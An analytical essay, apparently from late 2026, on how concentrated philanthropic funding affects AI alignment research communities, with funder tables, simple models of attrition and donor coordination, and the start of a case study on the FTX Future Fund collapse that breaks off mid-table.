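# Funding cliffs and dependence on a single funder in new alignment research communities

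## How new alignment subfields are funded, and by whom

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them, and how to tell when they do not. It is part of AI safety, which also covers security, misuse and policy. AI companies employ many alignment researchers. Many of those who work at nonprofits, at universities or independently depend on philanthropic grants, and a few donors supply most of that money. Funders who hope to start work on a neglected problem therefore need to know what happens to these researchers when a grant programme ends, or when a large donor collapses or changes its priorities.

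Alignment research agendas differ greatly in size. Interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings, has company teams, university laboratories and several funders. Corrigibility, the problem of building systems that accept correction and shutdown, has a dedicated fund whose first round gave a total of $132,000 to eight applicants, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running survey of donors by the public grantmaking platform Manifund.

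A seeded subfield is a research community that exists mainly because a funder or programme paid people to start working on its problem. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, claims in *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* to have helped start two such communities on the edges of alignment. One studies digital sentience, the question of whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. The other studies hardware-enabled mechanisms, computer chip features that would let outsiders verify or limit how people use the chips.

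### Why the first backer is often the only one

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It looks for causes that are important, tractable and neglected. Open Philanthropy's review of 2024 defined a neglected cause as one that gets little attention from others, especially other philanthropists, relative to its importance. A funder that applies this test will keep entering fields where it is the only funder, as Open Philanthropy did when it began funding AI safety in 2015.

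Researchers working on a new agenda also have very little to show a second donor. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger recalls that the early AI grants felt highly speculative, and that the field lacked trained people and a clear idea of what to do. The money therefore went to young research centres and training schemes. A $250,000 grant in 2019 went to a students' side project that later became MATS, a programme that places newcomers with experienced research mentors. Few donors would have predicted its later success from its first cohort, which had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now takes around 100 fellows at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

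Some agendas start with much less money. In regranting, a funder gives money to another person or organisation, who then chooses the recipients. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026) describes several cases in which a small grant from a regrantor came first. In October 2023 Joel Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of Robert Long's time, so that Long could study AI consciousness instead of applying for jobs. Long founded Eleos AI a year later, and it has since raised more than $2 million. In August 2023 four regrantors gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a group that applies a branch of mathematical statistics to the training of neural networks. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, a new alignment organisation with a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund picked these cases to raise money for more regranting and does not include regrants that led nowhere, so the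 cases are weak evidence of how often agendas begin this way.

Single-funder dependence means that one source pays for so much of a group's or subfield's work that losing it would end most of that work. The Timaeus case also shows that success doesn't necessarily end this dependence, because a group can move from a very small sole funder to a very large one.

### What researchers live on

How long a researcher can keep working through a funding gap depends on their runway, the number of months a person or organisation can continue on money already in hand. A researcher's runway depends largely on how they are paid.

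Individual grants are small. Joseph Bloom, an independent interpretability researcher, received $25,000 through Manifund in July 2023, which funded him for six months. The Long-Term Future Fund, for years a main source of such money, made more than 820 grants from 2017 onward, totalling just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, the charity programme that ran it. The average grant was therefore about $42,000. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making grants at scale in 2026, has given 95 people an average of about $59,000 each to move into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity.

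Waiting for a funding decision uses up part of an applicant's runway. BlueDot decides in under two weeks on average, but Coefficient Giving allows itself three months for proposals to train people or build the field's infrastructure. If a decision takes three months, someone on a six-month grant has to apply for the next one halfway through to avoid a gap, when only half the work is done. EA Funds expects that applicants who cannot get money in time may take a safer option, such as a PhD or a secure job that does less good.

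Fellowships usually pay a stipend for some months, after which the fellow has to find other work or funding. At universities, a professor's salary can outlast any grant, but the doctoral students and postdocs who do much of the work are often paid from grants. Those grants can be shorter than a doctorate. For example, a 2026 call from Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others for work on the safety of interacting AI agents offered up to $1 million over one to two years.

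How long a nonprofit researcher's funding will last depends on the employer's finances, which vary between organizations. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) announces more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025), which studies how to prevent destructive conflict between powerful AI systems, entered 2026 still seeking $400,000 to meet its target budget. Even a long grant provides less security as it runs down, and a group that renews a two-year grant just as it expires has, on average, about one year of funding left.

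Company jobs don't depend on a foundation renewing a grant, and they pay far better. Berger writes that some of the people Coefficient tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at large AI companies. But the company decides which questions its staff work on. A researcher whose agenda has a single philanthropic backer and no commercial sponsor will often have to give up that agenda to take such a job.

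### Three ways the money can stop

A funding cliff is a sudden fall in the money available to a research community, whether scheduled or not. Three events can cause one, and researchers get much more warning of some than of others.

The mildest kind of funding cliff is a scheduled end. A fixed-term programme is a grant scheme or fellowship with a stated end date or a one-off budget, so its grantees can in principle anticipate the end of funding, though they cannot know in advance whether anyone will renew it. The AI Safety Fund, for example, had a one-off budget of a little over $10 million when leading AI developers and philanthropic partners set it up in late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. It announced its latest grantees in December 2025, and Manifund judges that it is now winding down.

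Funding can also end because a donor who still has money decides to spend it elsewhere. The best-known case is Good Ventures' withdrawal from several areas in 2024, but smaller ones are common. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has stopped taking applications for its PhD fellowship in autumn 2026 while it reassesses the programme. Coefficient Giving's AI staff write in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post from May 2026, that they closed an open request for proposals to spend their time finding founders for new organisations, because they had too few people to do both. Coefficient's total AI spending was rising steeply that year, so one group of applicants can face a funding cliff even while funding for the field grows rapidly.

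A funder's failure is the worst case, because funding can stop suddenly and the bankrupt donor's estate may demand the return of money that researchers have already received and are relying on (a clawback). When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the FTX Future Fund, then a major new source of AI safety grants, collapsed too.

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, but its grantmaking had shrunk long before. It gave around $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024, then $1.2 million in 2025, across 20 grants where it had once made 100 to 200. People who lived on small grants therefore faced the funding cliff in 2025. The fund's outgoing managers attributed the closure partly to institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and work close to policy. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $1 million.

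Several arrangements can soften the loss of a funder. A departing funder may make an exit grant, a final payment that gives the recipient time to adjust. Bridge funding, often from another source, is short-term money that supports a project or person until they find longer-term funding. A handover is the planned transfer of a programme's people and work to other funders or permanent institutions. These arrangements only help in the long run if the work meets another donor's funding bar, the lowest quality per dollar at which a funder will still make a grant. Otherwise, researchers leave the subfield, which is called attrition. Some move to another alignment agenda and others leave alignment altogether, but the field loses much less when they stay in alignment.

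### How concentrated the money is

Until recently, AI safety received little funding. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based giving, estimated total AI safety spending in 2017 at about $9 million. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated about $40 million for 2019, counting only donors from the effective altruism movement. Most of the growth since then has come from one funder, Coefficient Giving. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

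Other donors did not keep pace with Coefficient at first. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which the Estonian programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn does much of his giving, distributed $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. Coefficient committed about four times as much in 2024 and ten times as much in 2025. The field therefore received much more money in 2025 but also became more dependent on Coefficient.

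Manifund's survey allows a fuller comparison. These are its figures as of 1 November 2026, in millions of dollars.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker that draws mainly on Good Ventures | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors | 60 | 200 |
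| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Pool of more than a dozen donors | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn's grant process; Moskovitz joined in 2026 | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | Joint grant rounds for several donors, new in 2026 | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
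| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that also makes grants | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Grant programme of a German investor | no figure | 10 |
| Manifund | Public grant platform with regrantors | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 4 |
| Total (arithmetic) | | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient's share is 72% for 2025 and 54% for 2026. A share describes only the largest funder, so it helps to have a measure that takes in the rest. The concentration index, which economists know as the Herfindahl index, is the sum of the squares of each funder's share of the money:

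H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is the sum of the funders' squared shares, so a single funder gives 1 and ten equal funders give 0.1. For 2025, Coefficient's share of 0.722 contributes 0.522 and all other funders together add less than 0.02, so the index is 0.54. For 2026 it is 0.33. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration, which is slightly under two for 2025 and three for 2026.

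The field has probably become less concentrated within a year, but the large drop in these figures may be overstated. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for $250 million of the expected 2026 money, and by 1 November it had not published a list of its AI grants. Excluding that money, Coefficient's share for 2026 is 62% and the index is 0.42. There is no 2025 figure for Astralis, although it deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months, so some of the apparent new diversity may have already existed.

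If the forecasts in the table hold, the funders other than Coefficient will give about $850 million in 2026, 50% more than all the listed funders combined gave in 2025. Losing Coefficient would still be a disaster for the organisations it supports, which have hired and planned around the new level of funding, but it would no longer set the field back to where it was a few years ago.

The figures have other weaknesses. The table counts some money twice because one listed funder gives to another. Many entries are estimates. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund's $40 million comes from private communication. Coefficient's public database omits some very large grants, including the $160 million for Resolution, so the 2025 figure, which Manifund built from that database, may be too low. But the table also omits governments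 and the AI companies' own safety teams, and counting their money would reduce Coefficient's share. The British government's AI Security Institute, for example, runs a pooled fund of over £27 million for alignment research.

The largest problem with using these totals here is that they cover all of AI safety, including policy work, training schemes and security research. Manifund attributes $409 million to Coefficient, but Coefficient's technical safety team gave $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024, and alignment research accounts for even less. The figures of 0.54 and 0.33 therefore describe the concentration of AI safety philanthropy as a whole, not of funding for any particular kind of alignment research.

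### Dependence that the totals hide

Regranting can make one donor look like several. The Survival and Flourishing Fund ran its 2026 main round for two funders, the first time it had more than one. Tallinn is providing $34.1 million and Moskovitz is providing $29.0 million, or 46% of the money recommended in the round. Moskovitz is also among the first funders of Lightcone Commons, and the launch announcement listed his contribution as about $5 million. A single three-year grant from Coefficient Giving supplied $25.6 million of the $71 million that BlueDot Impact has raised. In September 2026 Coefficient also transferred its grants for career changers to BlueDot, with money to run them. Applicants now apply to BlueDot, but the money still comes at least partly from Coefficient.

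This changes the figures for the field only slightly. Moving Moskovitz's money in those two joint rounds to Coefficient's line raises the share for 2026 from 54% to 56% and the index from 0.33 to 0.35. It can matter much more for a single group. For example, a small nonprofit that gets a third of its budget each from Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and BlueDot has three equal funders in its accounts. If each dollar from the two intermediaries has the average origin just described, about 61% of the budget comes originally from the fortune of Moskovitz and Tuna.

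An intermediary with its own evaluators offers real protection if Coefficient's staff lose interest in an agenda, because it may well go on supporting the work. But if the fortune behind Coefficient collapsed, the intermediaries' money would shrink at the same time as Coefficient's.

Donors whose money is separate can still be linked by shared advice. Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI, reports in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) that Longview and Coefficient have both endorsed it and recommend it to donors in their networks. In 2025, Coefficient directed more than $1 billion across all its causes, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors are formally independent of Good Ventures, but many presumably came to Coefficient because they trust its judgement. If Coefficient lost confidence in a subfield, several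 of them could stop funding it at the same time.

The most serious gap is between concentration in the field and concentration in its subfields. If a field has three subfields of equal size, each with a different sole funder, the field's concentration index is 0.33, the same as the 2026 figure above, but each subfield's index is 1. Trace, a grants database that Manifund launched in August 2026, lists more than 800 AI safety funders, but a researcher whose topic interests only one of them still depends on a single funder. Astera, a foundation too small in this area to appear in the table, primarily backs one group, Simplex, which uses ideas from physics to study the internal representations of language models. If Astera stopped funding this work, the field's index would not visibly change.

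Trace's data are not yet reliable enough to compute the index for each subfield, though that would be useful and Trace seems the natural source. Manifund warns that an AI system assigns most of the cause labels, that these labels may be inaccurate, and that the totals for funders that do not report their grants are best guesses. For the Tactical Opportunities Fund, Trace itemises only 9% of the money. Gaps and errors this large could easily hide a niche agenda with a dozen researchers.

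A group that depends on one funder can look for others, and some succeed. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the principal supporters of one research nonprofit. But FAR.AI is a sizeable organisation that offers both research and fieldbuilding. In the discussion under Coefficient's recruiting post, a commenter named five well-known organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and asked why they still had funding gaps if money was going unspent for lack of grantmakers. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that some good grantees were trying to diversify but found other money scarcer than Coefficient's. The grantmaker said others could use more money, but not in ways that met Coefficient's bar, or were waiting for staff to have time to review them. A group that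 depends on one funder therefore also depends on whether a few people there have time to assess it.

Diversifying can also shorten a group's runway. Redwood and Epoch get their runway from two- and three-year grants made by the field's dominant funder, while many of the smaller sources pay for a year or less. A group that replaced half of a three-year grant with a series of six-month grants would improve its concentration index but could easily end up closer to running out of money.

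## Models of how a funding gap shrinks a research community

A funding gap of a few months can do lasting damage to a small research community. The damage depends on whose grants run out during the gap, how many funders stop at once, what other jobs the researchers could get, and how the remaining donors react. This section gives a simple model of each factor. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative and do not estimate any real effect. A researcher who "leaves" in these examples stops working on the subfield's problem but may still work on alignment.

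### When the grants run out

Take a subfield of 40 researchers on 12-month grants. For six months nobody in it can get a new grant. A researcher whose grant has run out has a 10% chance of leaving each month, and everyone still there when the six months end gets a new grant.

If all 40 grants end on the day the gap begins, every researcher goes six months without funding. Each has a 90% chance of getting through any one month, so the average number who remain is

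40 × 0.9⁶ = 40 × 0.531 ≈ 21.

Now suppose that the grants expire evenly over the year, at 40/12 or 3.33 a month. Half the researchers have grants that outlast the gap. Of the other 20, an average of 3.33 face six months without funding, another 3.33 face five months, and so on down to one month. The number who remain is

20 + 3.33 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁶) = 20 + 3.33 × 4.22 ≈ 34.

With the same gap, the subfield therefore loses 19 researchers when the grants end together and six when the end dates are spread out. The 40 researchers face a combined total of up to 240 months without funding in the first case and up to 70 in the second.

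Savings help a lot in this model. If every researcher has three months of savings and starts looking elsewhere only when they run out, about 29 remain when the grants end together and 38 when the end dates are spread out. Without those savings, doubling the length of the grants to 24 months raises the number to 37 if the end dates are spread out, but makes no difference if all the grants end on the day the gap begins.

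Staggering end dates helps less than these figures suggest, because the example assumes that the gap begins exactly when the grants end. That is realistic for a fixed-term programme, whose end causes the gap, but a donor could change their mind at any point in the grant year. If all 40 grants share one end date and a six-month gap is equally likely to start in any month, there is a 50% chance that the gap misses the end date and nobody leaves. Averaged over all start months, 34 researchers remain, the same number as with staggered grants. So when the timing is random, staggering only makes the outcome more predictable. It also gives no protection if the funder collapses and cannot pay the grants it has already promised.

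The results depend heavily on the monthly exit rate, which is a guess. If the rate is 5% instead of 10%, 29 researchers remain in the synchronised case and 37 in the staggered one. Rates measured in other sciences are hard to apply here. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, estimated that a narrow rejection by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) led to a 12.6% chance of permanently disappearing from its grant system over ten years, but NIH applicants normally have an institutional post to fall back on.

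### How many funders, and how closely linked

Now suppose that a subfield has several funders, and that each has the same probability p of leaving in a given year and taking its whole share of the money with it. Let sᵢ be the share that funder i provides, and let Xᵢ equal 1 if that funder leaves and 0 if it stays. The share of funding lost is

L = s₁X₁ + s₂X₂ + … + sₙXₙ.

The shares add up to 1, so the expected loss is p regardless of the number of funders. Adding funders changes how widely the loss varies around that average. Each Xᵢ has variance p(1 − p), and if r is the correlation between any two funders' exits, each pair has covariance r·p(1 − p). The variance of the loss is therefore p(1 − p) times the sum of the squared shares, plus r·p(1 − p) times the sum of the products sᵢsⱼ for all pairs of different funders. The sum of the squared shares is the concentration index, H. The squares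 and the products together add up to 1, because they are the expansion of (s₁ + … + sₙ)², so the products alone add up to 1 − H. This gives

Var(L) = p(1 − p)[H + r(1 − H)].

With one funder, H and the bracket are both 1. With four equal funders, H is 0.25. The bracket is then 0.25 if the funders' exits are independent, and 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625 if r is 0.5. The table sets p at 10%.

| Funders | Expected loss | Standard deviation of the loss | Chance of losing everything | Chance of losing something |
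|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 30 points | 10% | 10% |
| Four equal, r = 0 | 10% | 15 points | 0.01% | 34% |
| Four equal, r = 0.5 | 10% | 24 points | 5% | 22% |

The correlation alone does not determine the values in the last two columns. The values for r = 0.5 are based on a 50% chance that all four funders make the same decision, for example because they share an adviser or a source of wealth, and on independent decisions otherwise.

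Correlation between funders limits how much diversification helps. At r = 0.5 the bracket never falls below 0.5, so a hundred small funders would provide no more stability than two independent funders of equal size. A subfield whose donors all follow one adviser may gain more from one independent donor than from several more who follow the same advice.

The usual reason for paying to reduce the variance, even if the expected loss stays the same, is that large losses do disproportionate harm. A group that loses a quarter of its income can freeze hiring or draw on reserves, but a group that loses everything closes. Suppose the damage grows with the square of the share lost, so that losing everything is 16 times as bad as losing a quarter. The expected damage is then the variance plus p², which is 0.100 for one funder, 0.033 for four independent funders and 0.066 for four correlated ones.

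Diversification suits groups that can survive a partial budget cut, but it can increase the risk for those that cannot. A two-person project with four equal funders that cannot run on three quarters of its budget is in trouble if any one of them leaves. The chance of that is 34% if the funders leave independently, against 10% with a single funder. The benefit of diversification also depends on the assumption that every funder has the same p. If a new donor is twice as likely to leave as the old one, replacing half of the old donor's money raises the expected loss by half.

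### Why people leave and do not come back

In the timing example, every researcher had the same chance of leaving, but real researchers compare waiting for a grant with their best alternative. Suppose a researcher earns $80,000 a year on a grant and has an outside offer of $100,000, but would accept a pay cut of up to $40,000 a year to do this research. They stay while the grant lasts because they value each funded year at $20,000 more than a year in the other job.

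Then the grant ends, and the funder may offer a new three-year grant in six months. Waiting costs $50,000 in lost pay. If the grant comes, the researcher gains $20,000 a year for three years, or $60,000, compared with taking the job. If it doesn't, they take the job six months late. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of a grant is above 50/60, or 83%. If the funder decided within three months, the cost of waiting would halve and a 42% chance would be enough. The example assumes that the employer holds the offer open and that the researcher doesn't mind risk. Without those assumptions, the chance of a grant would have to be higher for waiting to be worthwhile.

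Suppose the researcher takes the job, and a year later the funder offers the same three-year grant. Going back would now cost them $70,000, from giving up company shares, moving house and spending months catching up with the research. The grant is still worth only $60,000 more to them than the job, so they turn it down, although they would have stayed if the funding had never lapsed. To win them back, the funder would have to add more than $3,300 a year to the three-year grant. Short grants are particularly bad at reversing attrition, since the funder would have to add more than $50,000 to a one-year grant.

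Economists use the term hysteresis for an effect that persists after its cause has gone. In *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, Dixit (1989) modelled firms deciding when to enter and leave a market where the price moves at random. A firm enters only at a price well above its running costs and leaves only at a price well below them. Between those two prices, no firm enters or leaves. Uncertainty makes this gap wider than the costs of entering and leaving would alone, because a firm can gain by waiting to see where the price goes. Dixit found significant hysteresis even when the unrecoverable costs were small.

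The theory also implies that researchers have a reason to stay during a funding gap. *Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1992) notes that firms often stay in business for long periods while making losses. In Dixit's models, a firm that stays avoids the cost of re-entering if conditions improve. A researcher with savings may wait out a gap for the same reason, but one without savings can't, however good their prospects. Attrition in a real gap may therefore start slowly and speed up as savings run out, which a constant monthly rate does not capture.

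A subfield can also lose capacity that renewed funding does not quickly restore. Newer researchers gain tacit knowledge, such as which unpublished experiments failed, mostly by working alongside supervisors. Suppose the subfield's 40 members are eight supervisors and 32 junior researchers, with four juniors to each supervisor. If three supervisors leave, the other five can train only 20 juniors, so the subfield has room for 25 people even if the funder restores the full budget. If a junior needs three years to become a supervisor, a six-month gap could keep the subfield small for about three years.

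Supervision is already scarce in AI safety. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes finding mentors as a common obstacle for researchers entering the field. A niche subfield has fewer mentors, but the example may still exaggerate the damage. A supervisor who moves to another alignment agenda can often keep advising, and published code and write-ups of failed experiments preserve some of what the group knew.

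### What the remaining funders do

When one funder leaves, its applicants turn to the others. Suppose three funders each have $4 million a year and receive 100 applications for $100,000, so each can make 40 grants. One funder leaves, and its applicants divide equally between the other two. Each now has 150 applicants for 40 grants, so the success rate falls from 40% to 27%. Projects must now be stronger to win a grant, even though neither funder has changed its opinion of any of them.

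Decisions also slow down. If a funder's staff can review 100 applications in two months, 150 will take them three months. Successful applicants whose money has already run out then spend an extra month without funding. If all 80 eventual grantees were in that position, about eight would leave before their money arrived, at the 10% rate used earlier.

The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (August 2023) describes a real case of a rising bar. The fund's managers scored applications from −5 to +5 and approved those whose average score passed a threshold. They raised the threshold from 2.0 to 2.5 in November 2022, when FTX collapsed, and to 2.9 in July 2023. They expected to need about $5 million over six months to fund everything above 2.5, but had only about $1 million in reserves and firm promises.

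The managers also described a common type of applicant, a student or recent graduate from a leading university with some relevant experience and a proposal that did not excite them. The median application of this kind was just above the funding threshold before November 2022 and a bit below it after the threshold rose, so some people lost their chance of a grant even though the quality of their work had not changed.

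The Long-Term Future Fund attributed the pressure to unusually low donations and unusually many good applications. That fits the model, especially since Open Philanthropy had also raised its bar for funding. But the thresholds alone don't show how many of the extra applicants had lost another funder, because a growing field would have produced more applications anyway.

When funding is uncertain, even grants that meet a funder's bar may have to wait. The Long-Term Future Fund put roughly the bottom 40% of grants above its bar on hold because it was unsure of its future funding, a decision readers discussed in the comments under its *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*. One person who had applied at the end of April wrote that they had emailed twice over four months and received no reply. The fund apologised. An applicant in that position can't tell whether to wait or take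 another job.

Applicants usually respond to worse odds by applying more often. At the US National Science Foundation, success rates fell from 27% in 2002 to 20–22% in 2004–2008, and the number of proposals rose by 40% from 2001. *Peer Review, Program Officers and Science Funding* compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. Each scientist improves their own chances by submitting more proposals, but everyone ends up worse off because the total funding does not grow. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) found that the wasted effort may be comparable to the value of the science that the competition funds. After a funding cliff in a small subfield, the people who stay therefore do less research while they look for money.

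### Donors who wait for each other

Donors can lengthen a gap by waiting for someone else to fill it. The charity evaluator GiveWell, which advised Good Ventures, described this problem in 2014 in *Donor coordination and the “giver's dilemma”*. It arises when two donors are each willing to cover a charity's whole funding gap. If either learns that the other plans to pay, the best response is to give the charity nothing and support something else. Both therefore have a reason to hide their plans and wait.

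In a real example GiveWell had just faced, a donor told it of a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI could use at most $6.3 million, but the donor wanted it to have more. If GiveWell counted the gift towards that amount, SCI would raise about $6.3 million. If the donor had kept quiet and given at the end of the year, SCI would have raised about $7.3 million, so the donor's honesty would have cost it $1 million. GiveWell split the difference and set the target at $6.8 million.

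In *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, Bliss and Nalebuff (1984) modeled the private supply of a public good as a waiting game in which each person knows only their own cost of acting. In a simpler version with known costs, suppose a research group needs $400,000 and two donors would each pay all of it rather than let the group close. Each donor values the research lost in a month of delay at $40,000. Waiting another month is better than paying now only if the chance that the other donor pays that month is above 40/400, or 10%. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each donor therefore has a 10% chance of paying in any month, and the group waits about five months on average. If the donors put the cost of delay at only $20,000 a month, the average wait doubles to about ten months. Donors therefore wait longest when they hardly notice the cost of a delay, most of which falls on the researchers.

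The group may also get nothing. *Philanthropic coordination*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two donors who prefer the same charity but have different second choices. Each gives to their second choice, expecting the other to fund the favourite, so neither funds it.

A dominant funder makes other donors more likely to hold back. If a small donor thinks there is an 80% chance that the large funder would fill a group's funding gap anyway, each dollar the donor gives adds only 20 cents to the group's income on average. The rest frees the large funder's money for other grants. The small donor may sensibly give elsewhere, but if others reason the same way, even a group that several donors like can end up with a single funder and no other donor who knows its work.

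A large funder can reduce the waiting by committing first. GiveWell and Good Ventures agreed to finalise and announce Good Ventures' grants before the main season for individual donations. If Good Ventures had waited and then topped each charity up to its target, individual donors' choices between the charities would have had almost no effect.

If the large funder promises to pay in full, other donors may withdraw. Splitting the cost is meant to prevent that. Hoffman, in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, objects that splitting treats other donors as opponents before they have withheld any money. He also argues that Good Ventures' fair share should reflect how much larger it was than the other donors. His objection to splitting has some force for a seeded subfield, because a split leaves part of the budget unfunded if there are no other donors.

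According to Coefficient Giving, many of its top grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from a single source such as Good Ventures. Each dollar from another donor can then let a grantee accept roughly one more from Good Ventures, which gives outside donors a good reason not to wait. Such a limit would also magnify a loss. Suppose a group gets half of its $2 million budget from Good Ventures and strictly refuses a larger share. If another donor withdrew $250,000, the group would have to give up $250,000 from Good Ventures too, losing $500,000 in total.

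### The case for letting money run out

Some departures may be useful, although the discussion so far has treated them as a loss. When a funder starts a new subfield, it doesn't know which ideas will work. If it pays in stages, it can stop weak projects and spend the money on better ones. Suppose ten projects each need $100,000 a year for two years, four of them are sound, and the first year's results show which. Funding all ten for both years up front costs $2 million, or $500,000 per sound project. Funding all ten for one year and only the four sound ones for the second costs $1.4 million, or $350,000 per sound project.

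Defenders of firm end dates can also argue that funders rarely enjoy telling people they know and like that their work has not succeeded, so a grant scheme without an end date may continue out of habit. A fixed end date forces a decision and makes researchers persuade people who did not found the subfield that it is worth supporting. The researchers who leave are often capable people who can do more good elsewhere, perhaps on another alignment agenda. If a subfield's central idea turns out to be wrong, its funder should want most of its researchers to leave, because keeping them for the sake of stability would waste their time and the donor's money.

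The strength of this argument depends on why the money stops. *Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2017) models start-ups that raise money in stages. Investors value the option to stop funding a company between stages, but each stage exposes the company to financing risk, the risk that later investors will refuse to fund it even though its prospects have not changed. Investors can protect a company by giving it more money at the start, but this makes them less able to abandon it. The most innovative companies suffer most, because the option to stop is worth most to their investors.

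If the funder in the ten-project example has a 25% chance of leaving after the first year for reasons unrelated to the results, the average number of successes falls from four to three and the average cost per success rises to about $433,000. Staging remains cheaper than paying up front until the chance of such an exit reaches 37.5%. Above that, it would be better to give all ten projects two years of money at the start, even though six of them will fail.

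Fear of a later funding gap can also stop worthwhile projects from starting. For example, a project might need $1 million for a first stage with a 20% chance of producing $4 million worth of benefit. If that fails, a second stage costs another $1 million and has a 50% chance of the same benefit. The first stage alone loses $200,000 on average. The second stage gains $1 million on average and is needed 80% of the time, so it adds $800,000, making the whole project worth $600,000. But a first backer should fund the project only if the chance of finding money for the second stage is above 25%. In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's model, such projects can go unfunded even without an overall shortage of money, because each investor expects the next one not to invest.

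The case for staged funding supports stopping projects after reviewing their results, but it gives much less support to ending every grant on the same day. Who stays after a funding cliff depends at least as much on savings, family support and a lack of good job offers as on the quality of the research. Some strong researchers will leave first because employers want them most.

Whether a funding gap causes useful selection or waste depends on how good the leavers' work was before the gap. Assessors who do not know who left could score everyone's earlier work against the bar that the funder used in normal times. If most of the leavers fell below that bar, the gap mainly removed people whom a careful review would also have turned down. If many were above it, the subfield lost people its funder would have wanted to keep. Old grant scores would only partly answer this, because at least one funder,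 the Long-Term Future Fund, scored applications precisely only when they were close to its threshold.

Better work by the people who stay is weaker evidence of selection, because a setback may also change how they work. Wang and colleagues found that scientists who narrowly missed an NIH grant but stayed in the system later produced more highly cited work than those who narrowly won one. To test whether this was because weaker scientists had left, they removed winners with many papers but few highly cited ones until both groups had shrunk by the same proportion. The near-miss group still did better, so selection alone could not explain the result. They warned against using this finding to justify deliberately putting obstacles in the way of junior scientists.

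A similar comparison could work for alignment, because some researchers' grants expire during a gap while others' outlast it, often for reasons unrelated to quality. If the researchers whose grants expired but who stayed in the field had earlier scores no better than the average of the group whose grants continued, the gap removed people more or less at random. If their scores match those of the continuing group after its weakest members are taken out, the gap selected people about as well as a perfect review would. Wang and colleagues had 1,184 scientists to compare, though, and a subfield of 40 is too small to reveal anything but a very large difference. Funders would probably have to pool records from several subfields to get a useful answer.

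## The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

When researchers leave a field after a funder does, it is usually hard to tell whether they left for lack of money or whether weak work had driven the funder away. The collapse of FTX in November 2022 largely removes that difficulty, because the money stopped within days due to fraud at the exchange, not the quality of the funded research. The collapse is therefore a natural experiment, an event that takes money from some people and not others for reasons unrelated to their work.

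### A fund that lasted eight months

The FTX Future Fund launched on 28 February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects, an aim its supporters call longtermist (FTX Future Fund, 2022). It planned to give at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion. AI safety was one of its many interests, along with pandemic prevention, economic growth and the effective altruism movement. Most of the money came from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. The other major donors, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, were executives at FTX or its sister trading firm, Alameda Research, so in practice the fund depended on a single source of wealth.

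The small founding team wanted to test ways of giving money away quickly. An open call in March 2022 drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks and led to 69 grants, an acceptance rate of about 4%. Staff chose another 25 grants, and outside regrantors had made 168 by mid-June. The fund's own figures for June 2022 include some investments as well as grants.

| Channel | Grants | Money | AI grants | AI money | Grants under $50,000 |
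|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31M | 60 | $11M | 110 |
| Open call | 69 | $27M | 15 | $5M | 6 |
| Chosen by staff | 25 | $73M | 1 | $5M | 3 |
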